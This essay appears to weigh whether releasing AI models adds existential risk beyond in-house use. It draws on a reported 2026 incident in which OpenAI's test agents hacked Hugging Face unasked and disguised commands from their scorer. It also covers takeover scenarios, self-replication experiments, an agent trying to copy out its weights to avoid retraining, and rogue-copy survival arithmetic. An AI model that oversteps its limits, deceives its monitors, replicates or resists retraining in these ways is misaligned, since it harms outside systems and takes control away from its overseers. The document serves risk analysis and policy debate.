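The harm to Hugging Face was ordinary. To cause an existential catastrophe, agents would have to stay hidden inside an AI company for much longer and gain far more control.

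METR had studied the first part of this danger a few months earlier, testing whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored those models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to remove. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

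OpenAI's agents in July were close to being a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started the tests, but it had not authorised what the agents did together, and it took more than a week to find out. The agents were not hard to remove, however, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026) that the next such group could be much more dangerous. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, she writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her scenario, a hidden group of agents weakens the company's monitoring and recruits newer, more capable models. The company hands over more and more of its work until the agents control how it develops AI. By then governments and armed forces may depend on the company's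 systems, and the agents can seize power. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to start a hidden deployment.

The July agents made little effort to deceive people, but they did try to disguise their actions from the automated scorer. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators had, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. Cotra points out that agents could use the same techniques against human investigators. The disguises the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but better ones would be harder to find.

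Cotra's "more than 50%" is an impression of how serious the behaviour was, not a probability. If five steps remained, and each had an even chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the chance of a takeover would be about 3 per cent. The later steps might be easier, because the agents would have more control by then, or harder, because each discovery would make companies more careful. Some of her readers were doubtful. One listed possible ways for AI to seize power, from nuclear threats to a robot coup, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another asked why OpenAI had not simply run the tests on computers not connected to anything else.

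The public plays no part in Cotra's scenario until the end. If she is right, a company could withhold its model from all customers and still lose control of it.

### Would release have been safer?

The break-in shows that a model's agents can reach systems outside the company even if the company never releases the model. Withholding a model therefore does not guarantee that it is harmless.

But if OpenAI had released its research model in June, it would still have wanted to know how well the model could hack, and would probably have run the same tests with the same safeguards switched off. The agents would have attacked Hugging Face just as they did, and outsiders would have had the model as well. In the earlier example, release tripled the risk from outsiders to 0.3 per cent. If the in-house risk stayed at 2 per cent, release would add 0.2 percentage points to the total. That increase is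 only a tenth of the in-house risk, but it would still make release a mistake.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial test of this. It was already public when some of its agents joined the attack, so OpenAI had not learned enough from customers' use of Sol to contain it in its own tests.

Release can reduce the risk inside a company only by changing what the company does there, and the company can make those changes without releasing anything. OpenAI, for example, now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It is also building more isolated test environments and training its agents to stop when a task is impossible.

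The other dangers that METR described also remain after a model's release. If a company sells hosted access, thieves could still steal the weights and employees could still misuse them. If it publishes the weights, would-be thieves can download them instead.

One reason to think in-house use is more dangerous is that companies have the strongest models first and can use them to build even stronger ones. Counts of known incidents are weaker evidence, because a company keeps records of its agents and has to explain itself when they attack a well-known victim, while somebody who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may leave no records at all. A fair comparison would look at equally capable models and account for how often people used them in each setting.

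### Is it easier to supervise a few laboratories?

People who want to keep models in-house can accept most of this and reasonably reply that a government can supervise a few laboratories but not millions of users. OpenAI (2026) said in an update of 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, which nobody could have done if the weights had been public. METR was able to assess four of the leading companies in a single exercise.

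That exercise also shows how weak such supervision still is. Participation was voluntary, and until a company approved what METR would disclose about it, it could drop out without the public knowing. Companies could also remove private information from the report. METR admits that it depends on good relationships with them, and that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Yet METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the result as the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. If so, nobody outside these companies was supervising them closely.

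The investigation in July had similar limits. The three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI. But their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly in the week from 7 to 13 July. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's plans to prevent another. Kokotajlo wanted at least 10,000 researchers to have access.

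Comparing the number of laboratories with the number of users is also misleading, because a laboratory has to supervise each of its agents, and OpenAI lost track of more than a thousand of them in one set of tests. The company that runs a hosted model already supervises its users, but nobody supervises the company's own agents unless it does so itself or lets somebody else in.

Inspection is most valuable where there is the most risk to remove. If the risk from inside the companies is 2 per cent and the risk from outsiders is 0.2 per cent, inspectors who prevented a quarter of the inside risk would reduce the total by 0.5 percentage points, more than stopping outsiders altogether would. That is a good reason to inspect the companies, but it applies whether or not they release their models.

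Companies that withhold their models may be supervised less closely than companies that release them, which would weaken the case for withholding. Companies usually publish safety tests when they launch a product, and President Trump's voluntary testing scheme also covers models being prepared for release. OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a check tied to release would have missed it. METR designed its exercise to examine companies at regular intervals, whether or not they are about to launch anything.

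## The case that such agents could not end humanity, and the evidence on self-copying

Whether a company releases a language model matters to humanity's survival only if an agent built on such a model could do irreversible damage. Many informed people doubt that any could. Some think the models lack the necessary abilities. Others accept that the models are powerful but expect people to stay in charge of them.

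### What a takeover would require

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, listed seven characteristics that an AI system might need to take over the world with catastrophic results, and checked language models against the list. Six are abilities, which he took mainly from Bostrom's earlier work, and the seventh is a dangerous goal. He warned that a system might succeed without some of them, or have them all and still fail.

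| What a takeover may need | Language models in 2024, according to Baum |
|---|---|
| Increasing its own intelligence | Could improve at narrow skills by practising on problems they had written; companies' research and spending drove most progress |
| Planning against intelligent opponents | Poor, even on simple tasks |
| Manipulating people | Some skill, especially at deception |
| Hacking | Useful to human hackers, but unable to run an operation alone |
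| Inventing technology | Helped human scientists, but sometimes made up false science |
| Economic productivity | Made some workers more productive, but ran at a loss |
| Dangerous goals | Uncertain |

His model of the risk has two factors:

*risk = P(able to take over) × P(catastrophe, if able)*

Baum judged the first factor to be low and perhaps very low, chiefly because the models planned badly. For example, when researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words reversed, it offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". He did not put the probability at zero, because models might have abilities that nobody had noticed or that they were hiding, and because nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires.

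The second factor depends on goals. A model trained to predict text might, in principle, seize the world's computers to predict it better. To plan this, it would have to understand that there is a world outside the text, and Baum thought models might not. But he noted that this is not very reassuring, since a model that doesn't understand the world probably couldn't take it over, and one that does might have dangerous goals.

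### Which of these judgements still hold?

Baum's view of hacking is out of date. He wrote that the takeover concern was about an AI hacking by itself in pursuit of its own goals, and that the models of the time were only tools for people. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face described an autonomous system that carried out "many thousands of individual actions".

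Planning has improved too. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report draws on government tests of more than 30 leading systems. A year later, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours, measured by how long the tasks take a person. These results make the reversed-sentence example look very outdated, but they are weaker evidence about planning against intelligent opponents, because programming tasks don't involve any.

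In 2024 the most capable models for scientific research were specialised ones, and Baum expected them to be worse at the other things a takeover needs. The UK AI Security Institute has since found that general-purpose models give better advice than human experts when a laboratory experiment goes wrong, though the models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA, from start to finish. These results show progress towards inventing technology, but people did the laboratory work.

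None of these results settles the matter of self-improvement, which Baum thought might be particularly important for a sudden takeover by a single system. He would have been much more worried if language models were doing most of the leading research on language models.

Baum also suggested that the danger might come mainly from larger systems in which a language model is one component, because other software could make up for the model's weaknesses. A scaffold makes up for some of them. He recommended watching for increases in the abilities on his list, and said that a significant increase could justify stronger measures, such as halting research until the danger was resolved. At least two of the abilities have increased a great deal, so his method may no longer support his conclusion. The comparison needs to be repeated before anyone quotes that conclusion as reassurance today.

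### A normal technology

A more durable kind of scepticism rests on how long people take to adopt a technology, not on what models cannot do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect large effects, but over decades, because people have to turn a method into products and then change how they work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model came first, then code editors built on it, and then people who used those editors to make simple apps.

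Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this process is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because institutions and regulators hold it back. An electricity company will not hand its controls to an agent just because the agent scored well on a test. If they are right, people will have years of experience with agents in unimportant jobs before they trust them with important ones. To deal with catastrophic risk, they propose resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose drastic measures based on the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence, which they argue would make things much worse.

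Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon run the economy with everyone's permission, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could gain control of important systems without it. Hugging Face never adopted OpenAI's agents, yet the agents gained full control of one of its servers. Slow adoption does make recovery easier where systems such as power stations still have manual controls.

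Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to assign probabilities to their predictions. A median forecast is compatible with a small chance of disaster, so someone could agree that AI will most likely develop like electricity, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 2 per cent, and still think release needs strict limits.

A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, its own author included. That may explain why people read the essay, but it isn't evidence against the essay's argument.

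### Tools without aims of their own

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026 accepts more of the danger. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of doom. They regard agents as powerful tools that criminals and governments could use to do terrible damage, and they see little evidence that agents act of their own volition.

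They explain the attack on Hugging Face without any such volition. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected, so the agents learned to cheat and to cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, an enormous computing budget and a poorly secured test environment. This explanation is plausible, but an agent that breaks into computers because training rewarded similar behaviour does the same damage as one that "wants" to. People who worry about misalignment have long feared this kind of training.

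The essay calls misalignment incoherent because people use the word both for a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and for one that ignores instructions and hacks a website for the answer. This is a fair objection to loose uses of the word, but it does not apply if the first case is classed as misuse by a malicious person and only the second as misalignment.

It also says that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models "subject to reasonable safeguards". That condition is important for release because it suits a model behind a company's filters, but anyone who downloads open weights can run them with no safeguards.

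The essay's doubts about extinction are more persuasive. It discusses a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but concluded that an AI might cause it by secretly producing extremely potent greenhouse gases. The essay points out that it is unclear why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads. It argues for working on plausible catastrophes instead, since a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. This is sensible advice about priorities, but it doesn't rule out existential catastrophe, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future without going extinct.

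AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models don't fit the older argument for AI risk, in which a machine takes over the world to pursue an arbitrary goal, such as counting paperclips. Language models learned by imitating people, it argues, and mostly have vaguely human goals. But it warns that rewarding reasoning models for correct answers may make their thinking less human. It adds that human-like goals can also be dangerous, since humans compete for resources and fight wars.

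Peter Salib, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers essay, has also questioned whether an AI would try to build a more powerful successor. Like people today, it could not be sure that the successor would share its goals. Copying itself would be less risky, since the copy would have the same weights.

### What an agent needs in order to copy itself

Self-replication, in which an agent obtains computers and runs more copies of itself without human help, could turn a single failure into one that people cannot stop. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), from ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, describes what this would require. An agent would have to earn money, legally or through crime, use it to get computing power, and install its weights and scaffold on the new machines. It would also have to recognise when a strategy was failing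 and try another. To last, it would need to keep people from shutting it down.

An agent's ability to copy itself depends heavily on how it accesses its model. If the model is hosted, the agent's scaffold and memory are on one computer and the model is on the provider's servers. The agent could copy its scaffold and memory anywhere, since they are small files, but every copy would still need the provider and would stop when the provider closed the account. The copies might open other accounts under false names or switch to a different model, but they could not take their own model with them without stealing it.

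An agent built on an open-weight model does not need to steal its weights to copy itself, because they are already on the machine that runs it or free to download. Kinniment and colleagues did not test whether agents could steal weights, partly because they wanted to measure what a model could do if somebody had already leaked its weights.

*On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face got onto the internet, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. If all else had failed, someone could have stopped the agents by unplugging those machines.

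An agent that can copy itself may still be easy to remove, and even one that is hard to remove may not threaten humanity. There is much better evidence that agents can copy themselves than that they can resist removal or threaten humanity.

### Can agents copy themselves?

In 2023, agents built on language models could not copy themselves in the real world. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks, all of which the researchers considered easier than real-world replication. The agents solved only the easiest, such as finding a password in a computer's files. In one of the hardest, an agent had to trick a student who had agreed to take part into revealing a university password. It took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name. The researchers thought the agents were far from being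 able to replicate, but warned that their tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models.

The UK AI Security Institute later built RepliBench, a larger set of 20 tests that cover separate parts of self-copying, such as buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

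This is a steep rise, but success on separate tasks is not the same as replication. The 11 tests cover four stages: getting the weights, getting computers, starting a copy, and keeping it running. If an agent had a 60 per cent chance at each stage, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four with a probability of:

*0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%*

Models were better at getting money and computers than at starting copies and keeping them running, so the later stages would lower the 13 per cent figure, while repeated attempts would raise it. Ten independent tries at 13 per cent would give about a 75 per cent chance of at least one success, if the failures did not alert anybody. The Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection.

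In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, tested the whole process of self-copying. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes agents that broke into a computer, copied a model onto it and started a working replica, which could then attack the next machine. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's best models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in one run an agent based on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

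The 81 per cent measures how well Claude could spread another company's model. The GPT and Claude models could not copy themselves because their weights are not public, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). Palisade asked them to install Qwen instead. Only the Qwen agents copied themselves, which was possible because Alibaba had published the weights.

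Palisade also told the agents to replicate and gave them targets with deliberate security flaws. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted by Futurism, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Other experts told Live Science that copying a large model would create suspicious traffic. One put the size of the copied file at about 119 gigabytes. Sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 16 minutes. A company that monitors its network should notice such a transfer, but many computers are not monitored.

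Researchers at the CleverHans Lab have since released an AI worm in a test network, where it spread by itself for seven days, taking over machines through flaws it detected and copying itself onto each one. AI agents can therefore copy themselves, at least when the agents are open-weight and the machines are poorly defended.

It is less clear whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. But *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 models in situations designed to put an agent's objectives in conflict with its user's, for example by threatening to terminate the agent, and more than half showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to steal and back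 up its own weights after being led to believe that a hostile party would retrain it. These tests were designed to provoke the behaviour, so they show that it can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use. This uncertainty matters less for the existential risk from public release, because a malicious user could tell an agent to copy itself.

### Could they survive attempts to remove them?

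*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for self-replication, grades a model's ability to copy itself separately from its ability to keep the copies going. The distinction matters because copies that people quickly find and delete do little lasting harm.

A simple calculation shows what defenders would have to achieve. If a copy makes *b* new copies a week and survives for *L* weeks on average, it leaves behind:

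*R = b × L*

Suppose each copy of an agent makes one new copy every two weeks until defenders remove it, and let R be the average number of new copies each copy makes. If removal takes a week on average, R is 0.5 and the population dies out after making an average of only one new copy for each original. If removal takes four weeks, R is 2, and a single copy has about a thousand descendants in the tenth generation. Defenders only have to keep R below 1, not catch every copy at once, though with open weights somebody can always start the process again.

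Nobody has measured R for a real population of agents, because nobody has publicly documented such a population. Futurism reports that Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the Guardian we are "rapidly approaching" the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Palisade's experiment partly supports him, because the copies were in four countries and no single government could have seized them all. But the experiment tested spreading, and its targets were not real companies trying to remove an intruder.

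The July incident is ambiguous evidence. METR's investigation did not cover what OpenAI's agents did with their administrator access to the company's research cluster. Platformer reports that Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, argues that nothing made public rules out that the agents set up lasting hidden deployments, or even copied out their weights. He is right, and OpenAI has reason to publish more, but this gap in the public record is no reason to believe that the agents did either.

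Defenders may also be slow. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran two exercises in which participants had to respond to a loss of control at an AI company. It concluded in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. Such exercises can reveal gaps in people's plans, but they can't show how long a real agent would survive.

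Two members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes as requiring AI companies to be able to turn off their systems quickly. Such a law would help with hosted and in-house models, whose weights sit on machines that the company controls or rents, but it would do nothing about a copy of an open-weight model on a stolen server.

### Could a surviving population threaten humanity?

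There are only arguments for this claim. Kinniment and colleagues ask what thousands or millions of copies could do over several years outside human control. The copies could spend money on more copies, write better scaffolds, train themselves further, and perhaps train more advanced successors. On that scale, even crude crimes such as blackmail could do great harm. The copies might also specialise in something far more dangerous, such as designing biological weapons.

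Money would limit such a population. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for a machine that can run one copy, a thousand copies would cost about $17.5 million a year and a million copies about $17.5 billion. A powerful model might cost much more. Copies that could each reliably earn more than they cost to run would pay for their own growth until they ran out of work or attracted attention. Copies on hijacked machines would pay nothing, but the owners might notice their computers had slowed down.

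Copying an agent does not necessarily give it the other abilities on Baum's list. If one agent cannot invent a new weapon, a million copies working together may not be able to either. The copies would also face companies and governments with stronger models, since the best closed models are some months ahead of the open ones. A population of such agents could therefore be an expensive and permanent nuisance, like computer viruses, without coming close to taking control.

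An online variation on *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, imagines a much worse nuisance, in which self-replicating AIs spread from the middle of 2026. They cause such constant crises that rival powers begin to cooperate, and the world eventually stabilises. The scenario illustrates how rogue agents, if visible, could provoke the response that stops them, though it is not evidence that this would happen. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published *'Warning shots' for AI*, is more pessimistic. It thinks that loss of control over powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and perhaps permanently disempower humanity, though it accepts that incidents so far have done no significant damage.

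The comparison with computer viruses fails in one respect, because a virus keeps the abilities its author gave it, while a surviving population of agents could replace its model whenever somebody published a better one. The population might start with a model far too weak to threaten anybody and still be running when a dangerous one appeared. The harm it could eventually do would then depend more on the best weights it could download or steal than on its original model.

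## How much outside developers add to a released model

Runaway agents could become more capable by switching to newer weights. An agent can also improve without a new model if somebody writes it a better scaffold. Outside developers have been writing scaffolds since AutoGPT, but their work is a weaker argument against release if the model's developer would have done the same work anyway.

One reader of Christiano's post on sharing information about AI thought the main question about any risky project was whether others would do it anyway. If people were about to build ChaosGPT regardless, a company that first tried something similar in a controlled test would lose nothing and learn about the danger sooner. If the company built a better ChaosGPT than any user would have attempted, it might create a new danger. The reader admitted that nobody knows in advance what people will try. Several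 companies might also build the same dangerous thing because each expected the others to.

Outsiders can add to the risk from a released model even if they build only what the model's developer would soon have built. Suppose an outsider writes a scaffold that lets the model carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, one month before the developer would have written one. The outsider has brought the ability forward by only a month, but now anyone can have the agent. If the developer had kept the model in-house, only its staff would have had it.

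Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge what the best agent anyone could build on it would be able to do. If outsiders regularly build much better agents than the developer built in its tests, the developer will underestimate the danger and may release a model it should have withheld.

### Getting more from a finished model

The simplest way to improve a finished model's results is to change the prompt, for instance by including solved examples or asking the model to reason step by step. A scaffold can also provide tools, such as a calculator for a model that is bad at arithmetic. Fine-tuning can teach the model to use those tools well.

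Another method is to have the model try many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed about 92 per cent of the time. This helps only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. A hacking agent can check at once whether a break-in worked, but somebody with 50 pathogen designs would have to test them in a laboratory. A test that allows only one attempt may therefore understate the danger of a model's hacking more than that of its pathogen design.

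Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques by asking how much extra training would have had the same effect. Let C be the computing power used to train a model, and C′ the amount needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. Then:

*compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C*

For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Other techniques in the survey had similar gains, though some made the model much more expensive to run:

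| Technique | Gain on selected tests | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

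Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, which a small company could afford, and 0.01 per cent is $5,000, which a hobbyist could afford.

These figures are a rough guide to what was possible in 2023. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, which may have used tests that favoured the techniques, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. One of their calculations gave a 1.2-million-fold gain on a mathematics test, and they thought some of the estimates in that set were implausibly high. They also suspected that combining several techniques would produce a smaller gain than multiplying the individual gains suggests.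 The measure makes no sense for many agents, because no amount of extra training would let a bare model browse the web.

The survey also does not show what outsiders in particular contribute, because the models' own developers invented many of the techniques. OpenAI, for example, trained the model that picks the best of 100 answers.

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test a model with the best techniques available, treat the result as a lower bound, and leave a safety buffer for techniques that nobody has thought of yet. The size of the buffer depends on how much the developer's own tests have missed:

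*missed gain = gain from the best outside scaffold ÷ gain from the scaffold used in the developer's tests*

The better the scaffold a developer tests its model with, the less outsiders can add to the performance it measured. Suppose the best outside scaffold has a gain of 10. A developer that tests the bare model, with a gain of 1, misses a tenfold improvement, while one that tests with a scaffold that has a gain of 8 misses a factor of only 1.25. To keep outsiders' agents below some dangerous level, the first developer would have to stop at a tenth of the training at which its own tests would reach that level, and the second at four fifths.

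### What a scaffold did in Minecraft

Habryka had told Christiano that he knew of no fair test in which a scaffold like AutoGPT did better than good prompting. Another reader suggested Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, in which players gather materials and build things. A team from Nvidia and several American universities built Voyager on GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary interface, without changing the model's weights (Wang, Xie and colleagues, *Voyager*, 2023).

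In Voyager, GPT-4 proposes a task that suits what the agent already owns and can do, then writes a short program to carry it out. The scaffold runs the program and returns any errors for GPT-4 to correct. A separate copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, the scaffold stores the program in a library so later programs can build on it.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the earlier agents in the comparison. It made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average, compared with 92 for the team's version of AutoGPT. AutoGPT failed every attempt at four new tasks on its own, but with Voyager's library it completed three of them at least once. A component that one outside developer publishes can therefore improve another's agent.

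The team also removed or replaced parts of Voyager to see how much each one mattered. When it replaced the planned sequence of tasks with a random one, the number of items Voyager found fell by 93 per cent. Without the check on whether a task was complete, the number fell by 73 per cent. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5, so using the weaker model reduced the number by 82 per cent. These losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because the parts depend on each other. It makes little sense to ask what share of the ability came from OpenAI and what share from the scaffold, since a bad version of either greatly reduced the number of items found.

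The comparison has some weaknesses. The tool tests used only three runs per agent, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt the rival agents to Minecraft themselves. Voyager also received the game state as text and controlled its character through ready-made commands, so it didn't have to interpret images or control individual movements.

The reader who suggested Voyager agreed that a company could train a model to do better, but argued that because training is expensive, somebody will often build a scaffold that does a task passably before any trained model does it well. Habryka accepted Voyager as a good example but wondered whether it only showed what people do when they cannot train the model. He guessed that if OpenAI had wanted to play Minecraft, it would have relied mainly on reinforcement learning and needed much less scaffolding. Both could be right, in which case the main effect of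 outside developers is to make abilities available sooner, and the important question is by how much.

### A record that lasted nine days

One measurement comes from ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test run by the ARC Prize Foundation (unrelated to ARC Evals, METR's predecessor). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The foundation designed the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. On 3 February 2026 it announced a record score of 72.9 per cent by Johan Land, an independent researcher who had not trained a model of his own.

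*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that prompts GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 for up to 29 separate solutions to a puzzle. Some prompts present the grids as text and others as pictures, and some request a program that computes the answer. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the solutions, with their reasoning, and pick the two most likely answers, since the rules allow two guesses. On the public puzzles, this procedure solved 7 more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote among the solutions.

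The best score by a company's model alone was 54.2 per cent, from GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 by itself scored 52.9 per cent at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent. Land's scaffold added 20 points to the best score listed for any of the models it used. It also cost about 20 times as much, $38.99 a puzzle instead of $1.90, though he attributes part of that to failed requests that his system had to repeat. At that price, all 120 puzzles in the official test cost about $4,700, which many individuals could afford.

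Land also found that results got worse when he told the models how to reason or had them revise earlier answers, because their solutions became too similar. In Minecraft, however, revising worked well because the game showed whether a program had succeeded. A developer that tries only one kind of scaffold may therefore miss what its model can do with another.

Nine days after the announcement, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent, up from 45.1 for an earlier preview. Land had submitted his entry on 15 December, so his scaffold was ahead of the best score any developer had published for about two months. Google may have been ahead of him in private for some of that time, especially if Kokotajlo is right that companies take three to nine months to announce a new ability.

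The outsider in this case reached a higher level of ability slightly before the developer, who then overtook him. Land expected this and wrote that any fixed system's advantage over its best single model would probably shrink as models improved. But somebody can apply the same method to each new model, so outsiders could repeatedly gain a short lead. A two-month lead is harmless on a puzzle test, but it would matter a great deal if the ability were enough to cause a catastrophe and somebody needed only a few weeks to use it.

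Land's entry also combined models from three competing companies, which a single company is unlikely to do. The combination may have added little here. GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 possible solutions and did all the judging, so OpenAI could have built most of the system by itself.

### When the developer has the better scaffold

In July 2026, an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol had seemed to lack turned out to be present in OpenAI's own products. ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, consists of small puzzle games without instructions, and scores depend on how few actions a player needs compared with humans. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's poor early results to the official scaffold, which was deliberately simple so that every company's model faced the same conditions. The scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after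 each action, so Sol had to work the game out again every turn. It also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew too long.

OpenAI turned on two features of its own interface, one that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its models are better than they look, but the foundation later found a similar effect itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for Astra in both kinds of scaffold:

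| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, the same model appears nearly helpless or nearly perfect depending on the scaffold, so outside testers who use a simple one may badly understate what a model can do. OpenAI had designed the features behind the improvement and already used them in its products, so the improvement did not depend on outsiders' ingenuity. A developer that tests its model in the form it sells should not be surprised by this particular gain.

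Astra can also write parts of its own scaffold. In a version of the test that let it run code, it built a set of tools for each game. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check those predictions against what happened. In 2023, people had to design such components for Voyager.

If models can write their own agent software, skilled outsiders have less to add, because the model's developer can find out what the model builds by giving it a place to run code. But unskilled outsiders gain, because they no longer need to be good programmers to get most of a model's ability. The gap between the best outside agent and the developer's agent may shrink while the number of people with a very good agent grows. For existential risk, the growth in that number could easily matter more.

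The ARC results provide little direct evidence about dangerous abilities. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. A score of 99.9 per cent also leaves almost no room for an outsider to do better, so the test cannot show whether outside scaffolds would improve Astra on harder work.

### Who builds the agents people use?

Catalogues of agents give only partial information. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) listed 67 agents in use, each generally made up of a general-purpose model and a scaffold for planning, memory and tools. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), examines 30 widely used products in more depth. Its compilers began the work because nobody had clear answers to basic questions, such as who was developing the most influential agents and how they were evaluated.

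A list of popular products is useful for studying ordinary harm, which depends on what millions of people use, but less useful for studying existential risk. Someone who builds an agent to attack the public has no reason to market it, and a single unlisted agent could matter more than all 30 products on the list.

The leading developers now build agents themselves. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their private reasoning between steps and to continue from summaries when a history grows too long. It also says that ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, run the models in the same way. When Richards wrote AutoGPT, he added a loop that GPT-4 did not come with. Anyone who writes a general-purpose scaffold today has to improve on one that the developer designed for the model and trained it to use.

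The developer has already turned the model into an agent, which weakens the argument that outsiders will turn a harmless chatbot into something its developer never foresaw. This does not affect the other arguments against release, because a company's own agent can be just as dangerous in the wrong hands as one that a customer built.

### Where outsiders still have most to add

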